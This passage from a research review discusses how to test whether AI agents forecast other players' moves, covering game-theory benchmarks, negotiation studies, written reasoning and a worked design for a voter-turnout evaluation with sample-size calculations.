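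In the cooking game, a researcher would take an episode with a fast server and alter the network's activity so that the probe classifies the server as slow. If the agent then moves its partner to preparing ingredients, although nothing in the kitchen has changed, the network's information about the server's speed affects the agent's choices. An edit of the same size in a random direction should not have that effect. If it does, the original edit may only have disrupted the network.

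The same method could test for forecasting. For a pricing agent, the researcher would need a probe that reads the agent's network and predicts the rival's next price better than the last prices alone do. She would then edit the network so that the prediction changes from a steady price to a cut, while the prices the agent sees stay the same. If the agent then moved its own price in the direction that would be most profitable against the predicted cut, and did so with several different rivals, that would be direct evidence of strategic reasoning.

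## Testing whether language-model agents model others

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, most of it written by people, and then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Programmers turn it into an agent by adding code that writes its prompts, keeps its records and carries out its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness. Training has usually finished before play begins, so the model is already a frozen policy. It still adapts during a game because the harness adds each result to the text the model reads before its next choice.

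Some tests are much easier to run on language-model agents because an agent's memory of the game is text. An experimenter can copy it, change one line and ask the same agent to choose again. But such a test measures the model and its harness together. An agent may fail to anticipate an opponent just because its harness did not pass on the opponent's past moves.

A bigger difficulty is that a language model has already been trained on game theory textbooks and reports of experiments with people, whereas a pricing program starts training with no information about markets. A shrewd move by the language model may therefore come from forecasting what its opponent will do, recalling a textbook answer, or imitating how people usually play.

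### Recall, imitation or forecasting

In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for a sum between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, and someone who expects 19 should ask for 18. A language model that plays 18 may have reasoned this way, or it may have learned from text that undercutting by one is the best reply or that people often ask for 17 or 18.

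*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) alters the payoffs so that the published answer is wrong. Players ask for between 50 and 70, and the bonus is 24 for asking for exactly two less than the opponent but only 8 for exactly one less. Against an opponent who asks for 70, asking for 69 earns 69 + 8 = 77, while asking for 68 earns 68 + 24 = 92. A model that asks for 69 is probably reciting the published answer, while one that asks for 68 has at least taken the new payoffs into account.

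Changing the names of the game and its actions is a simpler test. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never names the game in its prompts and calls the two actions blue and yellow. A prompt in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) names the prisoner's dilemma and states its equilibrium, which the paper acknowledges as a confound. A model that defects after reading that prompt may only be repeating the stated equilibrium. Renaming does not fully solve this problem, because a model may still recognise the game from its payoffs. An agent that forecasts its opponent's moves also has some reason to react to a name if it expects the opponent to react, so the opponent should be a program that ignores names.

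In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed both the names and the familiar payoffs. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered perfectly on textbook games. On random payoff tables, it succeeded in 34 per cent of games with two actions per player, 18 per cent with three and 2 per cent with five. Nie and colleagues attribute the perfect textbook score to recall, which is plausible, but the random games were also harder because the model had to state how often each player should choose each action, and random payoffs rarely have answers as simple as 50–50. Keeping the textbook payoffs and changing only the names would be a cleaner test of recall.

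A model cannot recall a published answer to an unfamiliar game. Zhang and Sarkar invented such a game for five players in a ring. With each further step of reasoning, a player's best request changes from 20 to 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Because of the jumps from 11 to 18 and from 12 to 19, a model cannot find every answer by subtracting three. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses arbitrary payoffs, such as 3.7 and 9.1 points, and an opponent whose type the model does not know.

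Imitation is harder to rule out, because people also forecast what others will do, so an agent that copied human play well would look strategic. The most useful test is to swap the agent's partner for one that behaves unlike a person, such as a program that follows an odd but learnable rule.

| Change | An agent that forecasts | An agent that recalls | An agent that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
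| New names, same payoffs | Makes the same choice | May lose the answer | May react as people do to names |
| Payoffs that make the textbook answer wrong | Finds the new best reply | Gives the old answer | Chooses roughly what people would |
| A game nobody has published | Finds a sensible reply | Has nothing to recall | Borrows habits from similar games |
| An opponent with an unusual rule | Adjusts to the rule | Gives the textbook answer | Plays as if against a person |

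### Predicting an opponent's next move

Researchers can also ask an agent what another player will do next and check the answer. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026; first appeared June 2025) did this for 15 models, all now long out of date, in ten games presented as images and text. The best model, OpenAI's o3, predicted 46.6 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 23.0 per cent for random guessing. It did far better than guessing in the cooperative card game Hanabi (61.2 against 8.8 per cent) but worse in the video game Pong (25.8 against 33.3 per cent).

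In 2026, Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B against opponents that reasoned between zero and nine steps ahead. When the prompt described the opponent's depth of reasoning, three of the models gave exactly the right reply in 71 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet did so in only 41 to 54 per cent, mostly because it stopped one step short. These models can evidently predict an opponent's moves from its incentives, even in an altered or newly invented game, if they know how many steps ahead the opponent reasons.

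In a second condition, the models saw 30 of the opponent's past actions instead of a description. They gave the answer marked correct in 81 to 91 per cent of trials in the altered 11–20 game and 55 to 66 per cent in the ring game. The figure was only 10 to 18 per cent in an auction and under 3 per cent in a bargaining game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy falls sharply when models have to infer an opponent's depth from its play.

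The marking may explain much of that fall. It assumed that the opponent would always take its usual action, although the opponent's past actions included deliberate randomness. Against the deepest opponent in the 11–20 game, the answer marked correct was 50, but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. By the study's own formula, that opponent asked for 52 only about 76 per cent of the time. Asking for 50 earns 74 when the opponent asks for 52 and about 50 otherwise, or about 68 on average. Asking for 70 always earns 70, so it was the better choice. In the bargaining game, too, the answer marked correct against an opponent that reasons three steps ahead earns about 5.7 on average, while a more cautious claim earns about 9.4.

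#### Using a belief and working one out

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring forecasts against the opponent's true probabilities. The game is hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins a round if both players choose the same place, and otherwise the hider wins. The opponents were programs with known rules. The simplest learned how often the model chose each place, and others also predicted how the model would learn. In every round, the researchers knew the opponent's prediction of the model's choice and the probability that the opponent would choose each place.

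Their results show that winning is weak evidence of good forecasting. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, won about 37 per cent of rounds as seeker against one of the more sophisticated programs, when tossing a coin would have won half. After training on examples of good moves, it won about 52 per cent. A version that learned to write out a strategy along with its move also improved, but its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 from always answering 50 per cent. A seeker can win with poor forecasts because her best move depends only on which place she thinks the hider is more likely to choose. It is the same whether she gives the first place a probability of 0.51 or 0.95.

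Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, a much larger model, was poor at estimating what its opponent expected it to do next. Its mean squared error was 0.027, about twice that of always answering 50 per cent. When they replaced its estimate with the opponent's actual expectation in 54 decisions from recorded games, the share in which it chose the best action rose from 66.7 to 96.3 per cent. Shuffled expectations led to worse choices than correct ones, so the improvement depended on the content of the expectation and not just on having one in the prompt.

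GPT-5.4 could therefore turn a correct belief about its opponent into a good move, but often could not work out the belief from the opponent's play. Using a known belief is a modest ability here, because a seeker who knows that the hider expects her to look in the first place only has to realise that the hider will choose the second. The 54 decisions also came from just six matches of one simple game, and stronger models have since appeared.

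Forecasting people is a different task, because nobody knows the true probabilities of what they will do. *BehaviorBench* (2026) covers 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best scores on three tasks in predicting individual people's responses were 32, 43 and 49 per cent.

### What negotiating agents know about each other

Negotiators have to use the other side's words and offers to infer what it wants. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents negotiate job offers and supply contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues with five possible outcomes each, and each side had a private table showing what every outcome was worth to it. On one issue both sides wanted the same outcome, though neither knew it. The researchers had generated both tables, so they could score all 3,125 possible packages and check each agent's inferences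 about the other.

The agents reached agreement in 154 of 160 pairs (96.2 per cent), in about six turns. But only one of those agreements (0.7 per cent) was efficient, meaning that no other package would have made one side better off without making the other worse off. Among random packages that both sides would accept, 1.1 per cent are efficient.

There were too few efficient deals for the difference between those two figures to mean anything, and a deal can miss the standard by a single point. The value the agents wasted is more informative. Their deals lost 20.5 per cent of the joint value available, compared with 24.1 per cent for random acceptable packages, so negotiating saved some value. But the agents settled the shared issue the way both sides wanted in only 23 per cent of deals, about as often as the random packages did. Selfish bargaining does not explain this, because each agent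 lost points itself when they got that issue wrong.

#### Changing one thing about the reader

Li and colleagues then held the transcripts fixed and asked a language model 2,880 questions about them, nine for each of the 320 negotiators. The model, reading as one of the negotiators, named the partner's top priority correctly 51.2 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. It identified the shared issue only 37 per cent of the time. Its stated confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong.

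To find out where the answers came from, the researchers changed one thing at a time and kept the partner's offers identical. In two versions, the model read the transcript as an outsider with its own private table.

| What changed | Correct answers about the partner's top priority |
|---|---|
| Reader's own priorities matched the partner's | 66.6% |
| Reader's own priorities were the reverse | 51.6% |
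| Partner's messages in a firm tone | 52.5% |
| Partner's messages in an accommodating tone | 47.2% |
| Partner described as senior | 52.8% |
| Partner described as junior | 52.8% |

The 15-point difference between the first two rows must come from the reader's own table, because nothing about the partner changed. When the transcript was ambiguous, the model tended to attribute its own preferences to the partner. It had no reason to expect a resemblance here, though the assumption can be sensible when people are in similar positions, since they often want similar things. A test in which agents share their opponents' preferences will therefore overstate how well they model others.

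Li and colleagues also asked each agent what its partner believed the agent's top priority was. The answers matched the partner's stated belief 72.5 per cent of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2 per cent of the time. They conclude that the agents are better at following the conversation than at inferring what the speaker has in mind. But the same model answered for both partners, so the answers could have matched this often just because it interpreted the transcript the same way twice. Using different models for the two sides would help to show whether this happened.

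The paper does not name the reader or the two model families that negotiated, so the results cannot be used to judge what any particular model can do. Because a single reader answered every question, the finding about its own priorities may not hold for other models. The wasted value is firmer evidence because it comes from the deals rather than the reader's answers.

### Written reasoning as evidence

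Many language models write out reasoning along with their choices, so researchers can search that reasoning for forecasts of what other agents will do. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) collected such text from 320 conflict games between agents running on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet or Google's Gemini. In each round, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent were attacking alone, mutual restraint, mutual attack and being attacked without attacking.

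| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81% |
| Two agents who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents who can send public messages | 43% |

In the games with a known end, some agents wrote predictions based on incentives. They expected both sides to attack in round ten, because there would be no later peace to protect. Neither side would then have a reason to hold back in round nine, and so on back to the first round. This argument, known as backward induction, made up 27 per cent of the reasoning entries in those games and only 1 per cent in the ordinary two-agent version. The agents' written reasoning therefore changed along with their behaviour, which is some evidence that it reflects how they chose.

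But the prompt asked for the action first, then a message, then the reasoning. An agent that answers in that order chooses its action before writing any of its stated reasoning, so that reasoning can only justify the choice. Some models may have reasoned privately beforehand, but the game logs would not include that text. The agents could also have recalled backward induction from textbooks, where it is a standard argument, since announcing a fixed number of rounds is an obvious cue for it. A better test would make mutual restraint the best outcome for both agents. Neither would then gain by attacking a peaceful opponent in the last round, so announcing the number of rounds should no longer lead to more attacks. If it still did, recall would be the likelier explanation.

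Written reasoning is more useful if the agent forecasts its opponent's move before acting, because researchers can then check the forecast against what the opponent does. *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) built this check into training by rewarding agents whose written predictions matched the opponent's actual reasoning and next move. Agents trained this way will write forecasts because forecasts earned reward, so only the accuracy of the forecasts is informative.

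Researchers also need to know whether a model's forecast affects its choice. Replacing GPT-5.4's stated beliefs with correct ones changed its actions, so those beliefs did affect its choices. In a separate test on a smaller trained model, Xie and colleagues found that swapping true beliefs for shuffled ones changed only 10.3 per cent of its actions. Consistency alone is a poor guide to forecast accuracy, since the parts of another model's answers agreed with one another more than 99 per cent of the time, but its forecasts were worse than always making the same guess.

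#### Forecasts that an agent does not write down

The lack of a forecast in an agent's written reasoning is weak evidence that the agent made none, because models can solve some problems without writing out their reasoning. On one benchmark in *Think Fast* (2026), accuracy without written reasoning rose from 0 per cent for GPT-3 to 50 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1.

Asking for a forecast can also change how an agent plays. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored nine points more per 50-round match as hider when it first had to predict, in writing, its opponent's strategy and next move. As seeker it gained about two points, which could be chance. An agent that forecasts when asked may therefore not forecast unprompted.

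Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. A model given a payoff table might give the textbook answer, but act differently when it buys supplies or arranges meetings for a user. Researchers can reduce this risk by building the same incentives into an ordinary task and leaving out the language of game theory.

### Why agents that can send messages attack less

Researchers can sometimes learn more about why a group behaves as it does by changing how the group works than by reading its messages. In the conflict games, fewer pairs of agents ended in an attack when the agents could send public messages. Chupilkin attributes this largely to what the agents wrote, such as promises, proposed rules and appeals to trust.

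The timing of the attacks suggests a different cause. The agents chose simultaneously and could read each other's messages only from the second round onwards. Yet nearly all the attacks came in the first round, in 51 of 80 games without messages and 33 of 80 with them. Most of the fall in attacks therefore happened before any agent had read a message. When no agent attacked in the first round, peace nearly always lasted, with or without messages, so the promises could have prevented few later attacks.

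The group figure also understates how much the agents' behaviour changed, because one attacker is enough to end a game. Without messages, both agents attacked in 27 games and only one attacked in 25. With messages, those counts were 7 and 27. The share of individual agents that attacked fell from 49 to 26 per cent.

Telling agents about the messages was apparently enough to make them attack less. An agent might be reasoning strategically, attacking less because it expects the other agent, which can also send messages, to do the same. But mentioning messages in the prompt may also just suggest cooperation, as it would in many of the texts the model was trained on. To separate these explanations, a researcher could tell an agent that it can send messages, but that the other agent does not know this and will never see them. If the agent still attacked less, the wording of the prompt would be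 the more likely cause.

### Simulated voters and real turnout

*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) simulated an election with about 20,000 language-model agents. Each agent had a demographic profile from US census data and a place in a real Twitter network. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. They read and wrote posts, reported how likely they were to vote, and made a final choice on election day.

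The simulation imitated an experiment on 61 million Facebook users that Bond and colleagues reported in 2012. In that experiment, a message that showed people which of their friends had voted raised turnout, while a plain reminder to vote had no measurable effect. In the simulation, the social message raised turnout by 5.6 per cent on average and the plain reminder by 1.2 per cent. The social message worked better in both cases, but the simulated effects were larger than the real ones.

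Even an exact match between simulated and actual total turnout would have been weak evidence about how the agents chose. Before the simulation began, another language model had given every agent a political description that included how regularly it voted, such as "consistent progressive voter", and the election-day prompt repeated this description. A short program that turned each description into a fixed probability of voting might produce the same total without any language model. That program is the natural null model for the total. If a simulation does no better than the program, its result does not show that the agents' reasoning contributes anything.

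The response to the social message is better evidence, because such a program would ignore messages. It suggests that the agents reacted to information about other people, but not that they calculated whether their own votes would matter. In one version of the message, agents read that 14,625 users were likely to vote. That would give a citizen who votes only to change the result a reason to stay at home, but the simulated citizens became more likely to vote. People might respond this way because of social pressure, while language models might simply be imitating them. The models' training data may also have included accounts of the Facebook experiment, which was well known long before they were trained.

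Matching the size of the effect more closely would not rule out these explanations, because researchers could do that by adjusting the prompts or the agents' descriptions. Individual voting histories are harder to match this way, as Fowler's comparison with South Bend showed.

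## A turnout evaluation for AI agents, worked through

Shirani and Bayati's simulated citizens could vote or abstain, but voting cost them nothing and they earned nothing if their side won. Nobody appears to have published a test of AI agents in the turnout game itself, where each agent has to weigh a cost against the chance of changing the result. Most work on AI voters concerns which ballot an agent casts. In *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki used deep reinforcement learning to train voters, which learned to manipulate elections. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues show a language model everyone else's ballots and compare its ballot with every alternative. They have published the benchmark's design and some baselines, but no results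 for any model.

Attendance games are closer, because agents choose whether to turn up. In the El Farol problem, going to a bar is worthwhile only if it is not too crowded. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) gave this problem to language-model agents that could talk to one another. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), attendance among the 20 agents hovered slightly above the bar's capacity. As in the market entry game, a total near capacity is little evidence that any agent forecast it.

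The nearest published test is a game about avoiding a shared disaster. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players started with 40 units each and could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, everyone lost their remaining units with a known probability. A payment is like a vote because it costs the player something and changes the outcome only if the group would otherwise fall short.

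Four of the five models paid about an equal share, 20 units, at every positive level of risk, although paying nothing is better for the group when the risk is below one half. With scripted partners, the models played a best response in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best response happened to be the equal share. The last round came closest to a test of pivotal voting. Qwen3-235B withheld its payment as often when the group needed it as when the group did not. GPT-5.6 Luna mostly withheld its payment when the others' usual payments would be enough, as an agent that forecast those payments would.

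Huynh and colleagues also ran games with no risk, where paying could only lose money. The table shows how much each player paid with a neutrally worded prompt and with the same prompt plus a statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

| Model | Goal not stated | Goal stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
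| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Without the statement, an evaluator could easily have mistaken a habit of sharing for an inability to reason about the game. A turnout test should therefore state the agents' goal and include a case where voting cannot benefit the agent, to identify agents like Grok that contribute regardless.

### The basic game

The design below is constructed as an illustration. Nobody has run it, and the results it lists are predictions worked out from the rules.

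Each election has 20 voters, of which one is the agent under test and 19 are scripted players. The payoffs are those of the turnout game, with b = 1 and c = 0.1 for the agent. Each scripted player draws a private cost between 0 and 0.2 and votes if that cost is at most 0.1, so on average half of them vote. The agent is told this rule, the payoffs and the size of each side, and is instructed to earn as much as it can.

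With ten voters on each side, the calculated gain from voting is 0.176, which is more than the cost. With fourteen against six, it is 0.037, which is less than the cost. An agent that weighs this gain against the cost will vote in the even contest and abstain in the uneven one.

### Memorised responses to faction size

An agent can pass this comparison without forecasting anything. Bendor and colleagues' learners also vote less in uneven electorates, after enough experience with them. An agent trained on many divisions of the electorate can even change how likely it is to vote from one election to the next, because it can store a separate habit for each division.

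Suppose the agent learns only from its own payoffs. At ten against ten, voting earns it 0.076 more on average than staying at home, and at fourteen against six it earns 0.063 less. These differences are small compared with the effect of luck in any single election, where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. But after the agent has voted about 350 times and abstained about 350 times at ten against ten, the 0.076 gap is twice its standard error, and AI agents can train on millions of elections. The finished policy will then contain "vote at ten against ten" and "abstain at fourteen against six", which the agent can follow without working them out.

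Leaving the even contest out of training does not solve the problem. At eleven against nine the gain is 0.160, so an agent trained on that contest learns to vote there, and a neural network will probably treat ten against ten the same way. Language models may have learned a similar response from text, because many articles mention that people turn out for close races.

### The deciding test

The deciding test keeps ten voters on each side and changes only the opponents' voting costs. Just before an election, the agent learns that these costs now range from 0 to 0.5. The opponents still vote only if their cost is at most 0.1, so their turnout falls to 0.2. The agent's allies still vote half the time.

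The agent's side can now expect to win by about 4.5 votes to two without the agent's vote. The probability that the other votes are tied is 0.088, and the probability that the agent's side is one behind is 0.042. The agent's gain from voting is half the sum of these probabilities, or 0.065. This is less than the cost of 0.1, so the agent should stay at home, even though its own cost, prize and past payoffs have not changed.

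Only the first election after the announcement counts, because an agent with any memory could later learn from its payoffs to abstain. People seem to learn this within a few dozen rounds. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues, 2026), groups of five voted for 25 rounds on how to share a common fund. People abstained 2.4 per cent of the time when voting was free and 40 per cent of the time when it cost the most. When voting had a cost, those who had abstained and earned relatively well were more likely to abstain again.

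#### Why the allies are scripted

If other AI agents filled the allies' seats, they would hear the same news and might stay at home too. If the allies' turnout fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the gain from voting would be 0.113, and voting would be the better choice again. If turnout fell to 0.2, the gain would be 0.217, higher than before the announcement. An agent that expected this would vote, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it had ignored the news.

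Theory does not give a single correct forecast of how the allies will behave either. *The Symmetric Equilibria of Symmetric Voter Participation Games with Complete Information* (Noldeke and Peña) confirmed Palfrey and Rosenthal's conjecture that such games can have several equilibria in which everyone follows the same rule. Scripted allies remove this ambiguity because the agent knows what they will do.

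#### What to leave out of training

A language model can work out from text what the opponents' costs imply, but a network trained by reward has to learn this from elections in which those costs matter. If the training elections are too similar to the test, the network may just memorize the answer.

One solution is to train the agent on cases where its opponents' voting costs are high only when its own side has between four and seven members. At those sizes, learning that opponents' costs are high has the opposite effect. A side of six facing fourteen normally has little chance of winning, but the contest is close if only a fifth of its opponents vote.

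| Agent's side and opponents | Gain when half the opponents vote | Gain when a fifth of them vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 10 | 0.176 (vote) | 0.065 (abstain) |
| 6 against 14 | 0.037 (abstain) | 0.201 (vote) |

In training, voting is always worthwhile when opponents' costs are high. Ten-against-ten contests appear only with normal costs, and voting is worthwhile there too. An agent that has memorised which choices were worthwhile in training will therefore vote in the deciding test, while one that predicts its opponents' turnout will abstain.

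The six-against-fourteen contest also shows whether a trained agent has learned what the announcement means. It is a second test for a language model that has trained on neither contest, since the same announcement should make the model abstain in one contest and vote in the other. A model that votes less whenever it reads about rising costs will fail in the contest where it should vote.

An agent could pass by estimating each side's votes and voting if the totals look close, and this would still count as strategic reasoning even if the agent never calculated a probability.

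### Additional news and scripted controls

Three further conditions help to interpret the main result. In one, the agent hears the same words about rising costs, but for voters in a different district. This should not affect whether it votes, so any fall in turnout would be a reaction to the wording.

In another condition, the agent sees a record of past elections instead of the opponents' cost range. In the record, the same opponents play another group, and about a fifth of the opponents vote. The evaluation includes this condition for belief learners, because the news about costs would not affect them.

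In the last case, the agent's own cost of voting rises to 0.6. Even a pivotal vote is worth only 0.5, so voting is not worth the cost, whatever the agent expects others to do.

Two scripted agents go through everything the tested agent does. One is a reinforcement learner that tracks its average payoff from voting and from abstaining for each combination of faction sizes and opponents' costs it has met, and picks the option with the higher average. In a new combination, it uses the averages from the most similar one it has met. For the deciding test, that might be ten against ten with normal costs or seven against thirteen with high costs. It votes in both, so it must also vote in the test and fail. If it abstains, the test combination has probably leaked into training, or the learner has had an extra election to adjust.

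The other is a pivot calculator, which works out the opponents' turnout from their costs, computes the gain from voting and votes if the gain exceeds 0.1. It must pass the evaluation using only the information the tested agent receives. If it fails, the instructions are incomplete or the payoffs contain a mistake. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made a similar check when they built punishers by hand, which showed that a pricing table could represent the rule they were looking for.

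With language models, the evaluator can also check that the agent can do the calculation. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the exact rules its opponents used to update their beliefs, its predicted probabilities were within 0.001 of the truth at 96.3 per cent of the 54 scheduled decisions. Errors in arithmetic are therefore unlikely to explain its poor forecasts without those rules. An evaluator of turnout could similarly tell a copy of the agent that opponents vote with probability 0.2 and ask it to calculate the gain.

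A correct answer would show that the agent can do the sum, but not that it does so when it votes. Three of Huynh and colleagues' models mostly identified the strategy with the higher payoff at each level of risk, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions stayed almost the same.

### Expected results and verdicts

These are the choices that error-free agents of each kind would make. The last three columns all refer to contests of ten against ten.

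| Agent | 10 against 10 | 14 against 6 | Opponents' costs rise | Costs rise in another district | Record of low turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner with one propensity | Current propensity | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Reinforcement or counterfactual learner with a habit for each contest | Votes | Abstains | Votes | Votes | Votes |
| Belief learner | Votes | Abstains | Votes | Votes | Abstains |
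| Forecasts from incentives | Votes | Abstains | Abstains | Votes | Abstains |
| Abstains at any mention of rising costs | Votes | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Votes |

Four of the five kinds of agent behave identically in the first two columns, so we can't tell those four apart by comparing an even contest with an uneven one.

The next table gives the verdict for each result. A "fall" means the 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop in turnout lies above zero, and "no fall" means the interval excludes a drop of ten percentage points or more.

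| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Either scripted control gives the wrong answer | Undecided until the test is repaired |
| Agent usually votes when its own cost is 0.6 | Undecided, because it may not be trying to earn more |
| Fall when opponents' costs rise, no fall when costs rise elsewhere | Forecasts from incentives |
| Fall in both cases | Undecided, because the wording may be responsible |
| No fall when opponents' costs rise, fall after the record | Forecasts from past behaviour |
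| No fall after either, but votes at 6 against 14 when opponents' costs rise | No sign of forecasting, and stored habits are enough to explain its choices |
| No fall after either, and still abstains at 6 against 14 | Undecided, because it may not have understood the news |
| Interval includes both zero and ten points | Undecided, so collect more data |

A positive verdict applies only to games of this kind, in which the opponents' rule is stated or can be learned. A verdict of "no sign of forecasting" is also limited, because the agent might forecast when more is at stake or when the instructions ask it to.

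### How many agents to test

A perfect calculator would go from always voting to never voting, and a handful of elections would be enough to see it. Real agents make mistakes, and some may forecast while others don't, so it is safer to plan for a smaller fall, say from 50 to 40 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of independent choices needed in each arm is

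(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² = about 385

But the choices will not be independent. Suppose each training run produces a population of 20 agents that learn from the same elections and are then frozen and tested one at a time. Anything odd in that run's experience will affect all 20. If the correlation between the choices of two agents from the same population is 0.1, the evaluation needs 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.9, times as many choices. Each arm then needs about 1,117 choices, or 56 populations.

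| Correlation within a population | Populations needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 203 |
| 1 | 385 |

With language models, a population might be 20 copies of one model that have all read the same history of play. The copies can answer almost identically, so the correlation could be far above 0.1, and a pilot run should estimate it first.

If an evaluator ran 20 populations per arm and treated the 400 correlated choices as independent, about a quarter of tests on agents that ignored the news would falsely show a significant change in turnout. Huynh and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing whole games instead of single players, and Xie and colleagues by resampling whole matches.

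Fifty-six populations are also enough for a useful negative result. If turnout were 50 per cent in both arms, the confidence interval for the difference would extend about seven points either side of zero, and so exclude a ten-point fall. Testing copies of the same frozen agents in both arms would usually narrow the interval further, because each population would be compared with itself.

The target may be conservative. λ measures how closely choices follow payoffs, and its estimated value for Levine and Palfrey's voters was 7. An agent with the same λ would vote 63 per cent of the time before the announcement and 44 per cent afterwards, and 16 populations per arm would be enough to detect that difference.

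### How the test can go wrong

**The prompt tells agents how to reason.** The El Farol prompt in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) instructs agents to stay at home "only when you expect too many others to show up". An agent that follows this instruction may well forecast attendance, but only because the prompt asked it to. If the effect shrinks or disappears when the evaluator deletes the advice and leaves only the rules and payoffs, that is a sign of this problem.

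**The wording or order of the options may drive the choice.** Yang, Dailisan and colleagues found in *LLM Voting* that the order of presentation influenced the votes of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, both long superseded. An evaluation can test for such effects by randomising the order and using more than one version of the instructions. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) offers an example to follow. It uses a threshold voting game in two logically equivalent versions, one about individual survival and the other about collective survival. If the verdict changes between equivalent versions, it reflects the wording rather than the agents' strategic reasoning.

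**Turnout can be too high to show an effect.** In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), five of six models cooperated 96 to 100 per cent of the time whether they believed their opponents were people, AI systems or a mixture. The paper concludes that beliefs about opponents did not matter. But cooperation could hardly have risen any further, and an agent's best response need not change when it is told what kind of opponent it faces. A turnout test would have the same problem if nearly everyone voted in every condition, even when voting costs 0.6.

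**The agent forecasts correctly but loses count.** Huynh and colleagues did not display the running total, and they acknowledge that some payments made after the pool was full may have been arithmetic errors. Such errors should become rarer when the agent receives the totals or a calculator. If it then passes the deciding test, it failed earlier because of its arithmetic.

Training can improve an agent's play in one role and not in another. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on good moves in hide-and-seek, it improved in both roles against the opponent it had trained on. Against GPT-5.4, which it had not met in training, its wins minus its losses averaged 1.9 per match as seeker but −14.7 as hider. An evaluator who had tested it only as seeker would have been far too optimistic about its ability. The deciding test therefore needs several combinations of faction sizes and costs. An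 agent that passes with some combinations and fails with others has at best a narrow ability.

**Average turnout does not show which agents reacted.** *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared nine models with people playing a prisoner's dilemma on a network. The model it selected reproduced the early decline and later levelling-off of human cooperation, but did not consistently match human behaviour at finer levels. Similarly, if turnout falls from 50 to 40 per cent, every agent may have become slightly less likely to vote, or a tenth of them may have switched from always voting to never voting. Because the agents are frozen, the evaluator can check by restoring each one to the moment before its choice and asking it many times, with and without the announcement.
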